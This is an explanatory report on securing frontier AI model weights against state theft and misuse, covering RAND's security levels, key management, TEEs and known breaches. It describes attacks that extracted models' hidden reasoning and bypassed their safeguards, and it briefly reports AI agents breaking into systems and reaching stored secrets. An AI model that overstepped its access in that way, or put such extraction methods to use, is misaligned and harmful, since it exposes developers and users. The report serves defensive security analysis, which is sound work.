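# Protecting AI models from theft and misuse by other states: how encryption, passwords and built-in safeguards fail, and what defence costs

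## What has to be protected, and from whom

A large trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network's answers improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one at least as capable as the best others of its time. Keeping frontier models from foreign governments has become a specialty within computer security, and since 2024 it has had its own scale for grading attackers and defences.

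The file is big but easy to carry. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security. At one byte per weight, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a model's weights deserve more protection than anything else a developer owns. They are the product of expensive computing, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and GPT-4's training data reportedly ran to more than ten terabytes. Developers also spent years researching better training methods. A thief who takes the weights pays for none of this. The thief still needs computing power to run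 the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, but this is a much smaller secret and it may be possible to work it out from the structure of the weights. The dollar figures are for models from 2023, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one does not depend on them.

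Another reason to focus on weights is that they are easier to protect than architectures or research ideas. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that research ideas can leak through a brief conversation. Terabytes of weights are too large to leak in either way, and few people ever need to read them in full.

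A developer can change a stolen password but cannot revoke stolen weights, because the thief runs the copy on their own machines and can duplicate it at will. The original stays where it was, so nothing goes missing. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with the RAND study's lead author, raises the objection that a better model will soon supersede the stolen one. Nevo accepted this in part. The stolen model does lose value in an economic race, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. But a model that could help someone do something terrible remains just as dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere.

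### Theft and misuse

A foreign state can steal a model's weights, or it can use the model through the developer's own service, as any customer would. This report calls the first theft and the second misuse. Misuse usually happens through the API, the online interface that lets customers send requests to a model and receive answers without holding its weights.

Misuse may require only an account, and it is already happening. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a hacking campaign, discovered in September 2025, in which the attackers used an AI model. Investigators were highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored them. The AI's output exaggerated what it had found and included some invented results, so humans had to check it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also cites analyses by AI companies indicating that state-associated groups use AI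 tools in cyber operations.

The developer keeps some control over misuse. It can watch the requests, close the account and rely on safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, whether the developer trains them into the weights or places them around the model. Theft removes that control. Monitoring of the API is useless against someone who no longer uses the API, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief can remove trained-in guardrails by further training. (Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, falls somewhere between the two harms, because it copies abilities through the ordinary interface.)

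Theft and misuse require different spending. Fortifying a data centre does very little to stop a foreign intelligence officer with a paid subscription from misusing the model, and built-in safeguards don't stop someone who copies the model's weights and retrains it. RAND's framework addresses only theft and explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, so a developer could reach the top of RAND's scale and still have a serious misuse problem.

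### RAND's yardstick

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, which they call attack vectors, and sorted them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the victim has not updated; using zero-days, flaws that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; cracking passwords |
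| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in encryption and login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less guarded copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Reconstructing or imitating a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading signals that hardware gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-in; military takeover |
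| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Corrupting software or equipment that the developer buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing an agent in a job |

Most of these vectors have precedents. RAND listed a vector if the researchers found evidence that it had succeeded in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The categories are largely separate routes to the same target, so even perfect passwords would not stop an attacker who bribes a developer's cleaner.

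The scale grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should withstand attackers of the same-numbered grade. Nevo discussed the staffing and budgets with Rodriguez and Harris. Later works that adopted the scale give some of the definitions more exactly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the definition of OC2, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the definition of OC3. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe OC5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a cross-industry task force.

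| Attacker grade | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers; groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
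| OC4 | Hundreds of people | Up to $10 million | Routine operations of leading state agencies |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The last two rows matter most for a report about states, and an OC5 operation costs a hundred times as much as an OC4 one. A leading power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which is consistent with press reports, cited by RAND, that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a single billion-dollar OC5 operation, if paid for in one year, would have used more than a quarter of that. Even the richest states must therefore be selective about OC5 targets. The cost of defence depends partly on whether a frontier model would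 be one of them. Thiergart and colleagues think it would be, at least once models can automate AI research, because such a model could speed up the development of its successors.

The budgets probably understate what states can do, because they cover spending on only one operation, and a state already has tools, stolen access and trained people from earlier ones. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo himself describes top states that can spend billions and combine digital, physical and insider attacks.

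RAND is less confident about its highest security level than about the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker matched to its level, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. This is despite stricter requirements, which rise from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the task force behind the draft standard hopes to make it possible, at considerable cost, by 2028 or 2029. Some developers have committed to far less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one promised, for its misuse risks, security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", which taken at face value means protection from a lone professional with $10,000.

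### Where the scores come from

RAND interviewed 32 experts: six national security officials, six prominent figures from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It asked them to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each attack vector was for each attacker grade. It then showed them provisional scores, collected their objections and held workshops with experts.

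Each score estimates the chance that a single operation of the given grade could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only SL1 defences, taking into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. If the attack consists of defeating a particular defence, the experts were to assume that defence was in place. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker is still far from stealing them, so multiplying the scores together does not give the probability of a theft. The scores are used to assign defences to security levels. If a vector scores above 1 for some grade, the measures against it belong in the matching security level. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, and a company that has only worried about criminals may not have considered these vectors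 at all.

The numbers are less certain than they look in a table. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The researchers discarded claims of infeasibility that known cases contradicted, which seems right. But showing the experts provisional scores may have made their answers more alike, and the remaining disagreement is large.

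The experts disagreed most on the questions that matter most to this report. They broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3, but split over physical intrusion, supply chains, spies, signals leaking from hardware, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. On AI-specific attacks, they agreed mainly that nobody knows the answers. Only six of the 32 experts came from government national security, and those six are presumably the most likely to have seen top state operations first-hand.

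The experts disagreed just as much about defences. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts even thought standard industry practices were sufficient, a view he considers refuted by the evidence. He also thinks the pessimists slightly overstate their case, because capable states have sometimes failed to get secrets they wanted. Experts between these extremes disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some wanted and others called unnecessary or unworkable. There was also a heated dispute about limiting how fast data may leave a system. Some considered this a superb and nearly painless protection, while others thought it useless and ruinous for legitimate customers.

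### One model, from training to use

Four protections recur throughout this report: encryption, credentials (anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or a hardware token), egress limits (caps on how much data may leave a system in a given time) and safeguards. They apply at different stages of a model's life.

During training, the weights are spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. Encryption can protect the traffic between chips, but as a rule a chip needs readable numbers to compute with, so the weights are unencrypted in its memory while it works. Credentials determine who may start, inspect or change a training run. Built-in safeguards do nothing to prevent theft at this stage. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a site, causes little difficulty if the whole run happens in one building, but it can hinder a run that spans several. Under the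 draft standard of Thiergart and colleagues, any transfer above the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and they concede that training across distant sites might become infeasible.

A finished model in storage is the easiest case for encryption, because nobody is computing with the file. The defender then only has to guard the key, and RAND asks for a dedicated key management system from SL2 upwards. People need credentials to obtain the key. At SL4 RAND adds hardware-enforced limits on output, so that an intruder who controls the software still cannot copy the file out quickly. These protections fail if a forgotten copy remains on a less guarded server.

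The model is harder to protect while it is serving customers, because the weights are back in memory and the system has to stay online and answer strangers all day. RAND treats availability as a basic constraint on how far a developer can isolate a commercial model. Safeguards matter most at this stage, since this is where misuse happens. Customers as well as staff now hold credentials. The egress limit can still help, because a thousand-word answer takes up a few kilobytes and the weights are hundreds of millions of times larger, although the answers to all customers add up to much more data. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special buildings for this stage, with strict partitions and links that can physically carry data in only one direction.

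Inside the company, researchers retrain the model, study how it works and increasingly use it to do research. From SL3 on, RAND wants them to reach the weights only through software interfaces that make copying difficult. Thiergart and colleagues go further and would confine the weights to isolated enclaves, keeping the experiments that AI models run outside them. They also expect a growing share of a frontier model's value to come from internal use. If they are right, the most valuable models may be easier to cut off from the internet, because they won't have to respond to customers. They would still need protection from the people and programs that work with them every day.

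RAND lists one more setting, where a customer runs the model on its own premises and the developer's protections depend largely on how careful the customer is.

### The public record

Two losses of notable models are well known, and neither involved a spy. In 2023 someone put the weights of Meta's first Llama model online. Nevo recalled that Meta had been giving them to almost anyone who asked and intended to publish them anyway. In 2024 a model from the French company Mistral, known as Miqu, appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a client and joked that the uploader might credit Mistral. Nevo thinks both cases are informative about open models but largely irrelevant to security, because neither company was trying very hard to keep its file secret.

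Bengio and colleagues reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and that still appears to be true in October 2026. The year's most alarming breach, which was not a confirmed theft of weights, came from AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually means keys and passwords.

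This offers little comfort. The Llama and Miqu leaks are known because someone posted the models publicly. A state that stole a model would have every reason to use it secretly, and the owner would still have its own copy. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators trace to Russian foreign intelligence, attackers put a backdoor into software updates that 18,000 organisations installed. They then selected more than 200 of those organisations for further attack, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and a cybersecurity firm. Their access went undetected for about 14 months. RAND adds that most such persistent attackers stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the public never learns of the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they know about.

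The absence of publicly confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that some state has already taken a frontier model, and thinks such a theft would have had a one-in-five chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate from 50 per cent to about 44. The starting odds are invented, and silence is certainly not evidence for a theft. But a developer that sets its security budget by the number of confirmed cases is relying on a count that would probably be zero whether or not a theft had happened.

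## Encrypting stored weights, and keeping the keys

Encryption turns a file into data that looks random, and only someone with the right key can turn it back. A thief who copies a developer's encrypted weights therefore needs the key as well, so encryption helps only if the developer guards the key better than it would have guarded the file. A frontier model's weights can run to terabytes, but the key is usually 32 bytes long, short enough to write down by hand.

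### Two keys for one file

Large organisations usually encrypt stored data ("at rest", in the trade) with two keys:

1. A program generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it, normally using the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that banks and governments also use.
2. The program sends the data key to a hardware security module, a hardened device that holds a master key and never releases it. The module encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under the master key.
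3. The program stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights and erases the plain data key.
4. When a server has to load the model, it sends the wrapped key to the key management system, together with proof of its own identity.
5. The system checks that this server may use this key, logs the request and has the module unwrap the key. The server then decrypts the weights into its memory, where they stay readable while the model runs.

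The second key saves work when the master key changes, because the module only has to rewrap the 32-byte data key and nobody has to re-encrypt terabytes of weights. Destroying the master key makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups, as long as nobody kept an unencrypted copy of the data key.

Data in transit needs a different arrangement, because the two machines may never have exchanged a secret before. They first use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret session key, even if others are listening on the line, and then encrypt the traffic with that key. Certificates, which are signed statements of identity, let each machine check that it is not talking to an impostor.

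Attackers rarely try to break the cipher itself. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so there are 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible keys. An attacker trying a billion billion keys per second would need about 2 × 10^51 years on average to find the right one, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. With a hundred times the computing power, the search would still take about 2 × 10^49 years. Cryptographers have studied AES in public for more than 25 years, and their best general attack on the 256-bit version is only a few times faster than trying every key.

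### Ways around the cipher

One of RAND's nine categories of attack, "undermining the access control system itself", covers attacks on the systems around the cipher. All four attack vectors in this category have well-known precedents outside AI.

A protocol, the sequence of messages two machines exchange to set up and use their keys, can be flawed even when the cipher is sound. In 2017 the researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could make devices on most protected Wi-Fi networks reuse values that the protocol should use only once. The reuse exposed traffic without revealing the network's password. Software updates fixed the flaw on devices that received them.

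Deliberate backdoors are harder to find because someone has tried to hide them. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency had promoted. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that made the output, and any keys generated from it, predictable. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks had strengthened suspicions of a backdoor. By then the network equipment maker Juniper had built it into firewalls, and in 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with their code. Outside researchers found that the intruder had substituted a different constant, apparently to read the traffic. If the original constant was one state's backdoor, the substitution transferred that access to the intruder.

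Ordinary programming mistakes can be just as damaging. Heartbleed, a missing length check in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library, became public in 2014. It let anyone on the internet read fragments of a vulnerable server's memory, which sometimes included the server's private key.

The fourth vector is theft of secret material on which a whole protocol depends. With that material, the thief can use the protocol as it was designed to work and doesn't need to find a flaw in it.

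### The stolen Microsoft key

The best-documented recent case involved Microsoft's email service. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data with a digital signature, and the mail servers admit anyone with a validly signed token. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make tokens that the servers will accept. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group known as Storm-0558 forged tokens using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

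The key was meant for consumer accounts and should not have opened government mailboxes. But combined with a flaw in Microsoft's software for checking tokens, it gave the group access to "essentially any Exchange Online account", according to an official review quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). SC Media reported that more than 500 mailboxes in 22 organisations were compromised, including those of the US Secretary of Commerce and the ambassador to China, and linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security.

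The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft, which had not discovered it, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2021, spent seven months on the review. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, reproduced its main findings that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", that Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors, and that its security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The Board also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing these signing keys in 2021, after the manual procedure caused an outage. This seems to me the most instructive detail, because the company gave up a working defence to keep its service running.

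When the Board reported, in spring 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

An AI developer has the same weak point at step 4 above, where a server proves its identity. If an intruder can forge that proof, the key management system will unwrap the data key and log the request as routine. Keeping signing keys inside hardware modules limits the damage, because an intruder who controls the surrounding software can still get the module to sign things but cannot copy the key and use it for years afterwards. Using separate keys for separate purposes also helps, provided the software that checks them enforces the separation, which Microsoft's did not.

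### Devices that must hold the key

A key is harder to protect from customers than from outsiders, as film studios found with DVDs. A DVD player had to decrypt the disc to show the film, so every player contained a key. In 1999 programmers extracted one from playback software and released DeCSS, a program that could decrypt almost any DVD.

The DVD cipher was weak and would have been broken anyway. Its successor for high-definition discs used AES, but from late 2006 hobbyists got past that too by finding keys in the memory of playback programs. The licensing body could revoke the exposed keys for future discs, but discs already sold stayed readable. A device that can use encrypted content must at some point hold both the key and the decrypted content, and its owner has unlimited time to look for them.

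App developers met the same limit when they began putting AI models in phone apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app markets. Of the apps with models on the phone, 41 per cent did not protect them at all. Many of the others protected them weakly, for example by using the same encrypted model in several apps. The researchers could recover even encrypted models with what they called "unsophisticated analysis". They estimated that a leaked model could be worth up to millions of dollars to an attacker. It could also help someone fool apps that use a model to verify their users.

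These numbers are now out of date. Since 2020, Apple has let developers encrypt the models in their apps, with keys that the phone fetches from Apple's servers. This stops people from simply copying a model out of the app's files, although the phone still has to decrypt the model to run it. More importantly, the most valuable models are no longer stored on phones. A model the size of Kimi K3 would not fit on one, and developers of closed frontier models mostly keep them in data centres and sell their answers. There is also less reason to steal small models, because anyone can download good ones for free.

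Encryption alone still cannot protect a closed model's weights from a determined customer that runs the model on its own premises, or from a state that controls that customer. The customer owns the machine that decrypts the weights, much as the owner of a DVD player owns the machine that decrypts the discs.

### OpenAI's sealed reasoning

Keeping the key away from the customer may not solve this. AI companies encrypted a different secret and withheld the key from customers, but the protection failed in 2026 without anyone breaking the cipher.

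Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers hide this text, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. But a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, and providers often prefer not to store it. They therefore encrypt the text, keep the key, and send the encrypted text to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request.

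The cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend testing these encrypted blocks of reasoning, as he described in Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*. If he altered a block, the provider rejected it. If he left it intact, he could submit it in a different session or from a different account, and OpenAI's service even accepted it for a different model. He inferred that OpenAI and Anthropic were each probably using one global key for all users' reasoning. He could not get the models to reveal much. OpenAI called his report unreproducible, and Anthropic saw no security implications. Green still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, arguing that it is better to fix weaknesses before they are exploited.

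*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company and get the weaker model to write it out. The attack bypassed the strong model's training against revealing its reasoning and needed only ordinary customer access.

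Without the originals, the researchers could not prove that the recovered text was exact. But on 120 programming problems, its length closely tracked the amount of reasoning the providers billed for. The researchers also decoded 315,320 sealed blocks from session logs that developers had posted online, presumably believing the blocks were unreadable. They found 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information.

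Encryption of this kind prevents outsiders from reading a block or altering it unnoticed. It does not restrict who may submit the block or which model may read it unless the provider ties each block to an account, a conversation and a model. Those ties make it harder for customers to switch models mid-conversation and for providers to reroute requests, as both like to do. Providers can clearly create such ties, though, since Panfilov and colleagues found that none of the other Claude models they tested would accept reasoning from Anthropic's Fable 5.

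The protections OpenAI added in August left a gap. A feature called compaction condenses a long conversation into another sealed item, and the security firm Xint found a way to hide one model's reasoning in such an item and get a different model to return it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* covered the finding, which Xint published on 26 October 2026. By Xint's account, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid a reward of $6,000, a small sum compared with the million-dollar budget of an OC3 operation. OpenAI has not publicly described the fix.

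OpenAI disclosed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, that outsiders besides researchers had been trying to extract hidden reasoning since early July. It wrote that the operators "did not break our encryption" but had manipulated the models' interactions. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence.

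According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It closed a route that let someone holding another user's sealed reasoning recover its contents, strengthened the separation between users, organisations and model families, and began checking answers for leaked reasoning before releasing them. It also confirmed that outside researchers had found flaws involving compaction. If Xint's finding was among them, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the flaw about three weeks before fixing it.

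OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports tests in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's reasoning. When the reasoning came from an earlier request, they succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. When it came from the request in progress, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

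This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and a low success rate gives less protection against attackers who can keep trying. The July campaign made 16,000 extraction requests during its busiest two days. If 0.2 per cent had succeeded, the attackers would still have recovered reasoning about 32 times. That is probably too little to train a rival model, but it could be enough for someone looking for a password.

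The same mistake would do far more damage with weights. If a key management system unwraps the data key for any machine inside the company, an intruder on any one of them has a service that decrypts on request, as Panfilov and colleagues had with the weaker models.

### Quantum computers and recorded traffic

A sufficiently large quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, which would break the public-key methods that most machines have traditionally used to agree on session keys. It would weaken AES much less. The best known quantum search would cut the work of finding a 256-bit key from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still far too many to carry out. Weights encrypted at rest with such a key should therefore stay safe as long as no vulnerable public-key method protects the key itself.

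No publicly known machine can yet run Shor's algorithm at the necessary scale, but the estimated requirements are falling. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a common type of public key, 2,048-bit RSA, would take 20 million quantum bits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million.

A state can also record encrypted traffic today in the hope of decrypting it later. Recording an entire transfer of weights means capturing terabytes, which is hard to do unnoticed, but an attacker may need to record only the exchange at step 5, in which the key management system sends the server a 32-byte data key. An attacker who had also stolen the encrypted file could open it once a quantum computer broke the recorded session, and changing the keys later would not prevent this. By then the model might be a decade old and have little commercial value, but any dangerous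 knowledge in it could still do harm.

NIST published its first three standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. Its draft timetable would disallow the methods vulnerable to quantum computers after 2035. Adoption has been quick for key agreement. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, said in October 2025 that the new methods already protected more than half of the human traffic it handled. An AI developer can move faster than the web as a whole, because it controls both ends of its internal connections and the new key agreement adds only a couple of kilobytes to each one. Signatures will probably take longer, because many hardware modules and chips have the old signature methods built in, and some will need replacing.

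## Protecting weights while the model runs

Encrypting stored weights does not protect them in use, because ordinary chips have to hold them in readable form for as long as the model serves customers. An intruder who controls the server's operating system or taps its wiring can read them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an observer reconstructed a model exactly, just by recording the traffic between a server's main processor and its AI chip.

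Developers that rent their machines are especially exposed. They control the software that serves the model, but a cloud company owns the building, cables and chips, and may rent neighbouring machines to anyone.

### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields data from the rest of the machine while computing on it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a way to separate the company that runs a chip from both the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data.

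In a data centre, a TEE usually shields a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel and AMD both sell processors with this feature, and Nvidia has extended it to AI chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how the Intel and Nvidia parts fit together. With the developer's key management system added, loading a model goes roughly like this:

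1. The processor sets aside encrypted memory for the virtual machine and computes a short fingerprint of the software as it loads. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint. This is the "measured" start.
2. The AI chip starts in a confidential mode and sets up an encrypted link to the virtual machine.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains the fingerprint, using a key that Intel has certified. The AI chip supplies a similar statement backed by Nvidia. These signed statements are the attestation.
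4. The key management system compares both statements with the values it expects. If they match, it releases the data key to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its shielded memory and sends them to the AI chips over encrypted links. The AI chips also encrypt what they send to each other.

An intruder who controls the server's operating system can still shut down the virtual machine, see when it is busy and measure how much data passes through it. But the memory and traffic look random, so hacking one administrator account at the cloud company no longer exposes the weights.

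Attestation proves which software started, but not that the software is free of flaws. An attacker who finds a bug in the developer's own serving program can get inside the shielded area while every signature remains valid.

Sources also disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the AI chip's own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Jain and colleagues say the weights are unencrypted there and the chip only blocks outsiders from reading them, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. Jain and colleagues are probably right. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection and measured only its overhead, and Thiergart and colleagues also treat data in this memory as unencrypted during computation. On Nvidia's data-centre chips, the memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to tap than ordinary memory in a slot, but a state laboratory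 with a stolen chip that was still running might manage it.

### The slowdown

Asad and Grunseid ran the same tasks on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, changing only whether protection was on.

| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving from one chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model from four chips | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model from eight chips | About 3% |
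| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Serving with poorly suited software or settings | 30–40% |

Nearly all of the slowdown comes from communication, since the chips calculate as fast as they do without protection. Each instruction from the main processor to an AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer when sent through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one package reduced the factor to 1.04. This is why badly configured systems perform so much worse than well-configured ones.

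Bundling does not help with the traffic between AI chips, which is heaviest in training. A training run that takes 100 days without protection would take 111 to 115 days with it. That delay is serious for a company in a race, but it would not prevent the company from training the model.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains from low figures, but independent results are not wildly different. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's older H100, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same bottleneck and improvement with larger batches on the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap, but with protection the larger of its two models could reach its limit at fewer simultaneous requests. Jain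 and colleagues, who are promoting an alternative, cite added delays of 10 to 20 per cent and say that most models still run without this kind of protection.

The largest open models in these tests are several times smaller than the biggest current ones. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so at one byte per weight Kimi K3 would need at least 16 of them, or two servers like the one in the test. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle efficiently under protection.

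### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption, a family of ciphers that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, would remove the need to trust the chip. Given E(a) and E(b), the encrypted forms of two numbers, a machine without the key can compute E(a + b) or E(a × b). A neural network mostly multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results, so in principle a server could run an encrypted model and produce an encrypted answer without being able to read either. An attacker who stole the whole server would learn nothing about the weights. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could perform any calculation on encrypted data.

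Computing on encrypted numbers is slow. Each encrypted number contains a small random error, which makes the cipher secure but grows with every multiplication. After a limited number of multiplications, the server has to run a slow procedure to shrink the error, or the answer becomes unreadable. Neural networks also use some functions that are not sums or products, which the server has to approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications. Encrypted numbers also take up much more memory than plain ones.

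The paper describing THOR, a research system from 2024, reports that encrypted processing of 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights, took about ten minutes on one graphics chip. The same chip can do this in a few milliseconds without encryption, so the slowdown is roughly 100,000-fold. Kimi K3 has about 25,000 times as many weights as BERT-base. Many large models also save work by using only a fraction of their weights for each token, but when the calculation is encrypted, the server has no way to determine which weights to skip.

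THOR and most similar systems encrypt the user's question but leave the weights readable to the server. Encrypting the weights as well makes each multiplication require more computation.

Special chips for homomorphic encryption are in development and may narrow the gap a great deal. But even if they made the calculation 1,000 times faster, a 100,000-fold slowdown would only shrink to 100-fold. A developer would then need about a hundred chips for every one it uses today, while a TEE requires about three extra chips per hundred. For now, developers of frontier models can realistically either trust the hardware or leave the weights unprotected during use.

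### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, three academic projects showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's trusted execution environments (TEEs). Two of the attacks also defeated AMD's. All three used a small device placed on the connection between the processor and its main memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What the researchers obtained |
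|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Access to shielded memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (newer) | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD-protected virtual machine |

Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says leaves no trace and needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that its equipment was second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took 45 minutes.

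*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team as WireTap, is the most important of the three because it works on current servers. It notes that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The team took attestation keys from an Intel machine that had passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. With a stolen key, they could sign false attestations for any machine. They could also pass Nvidia's check while running programs on unprotected hardware, by presenting the attestation of an Nvidia chip in a different computer.

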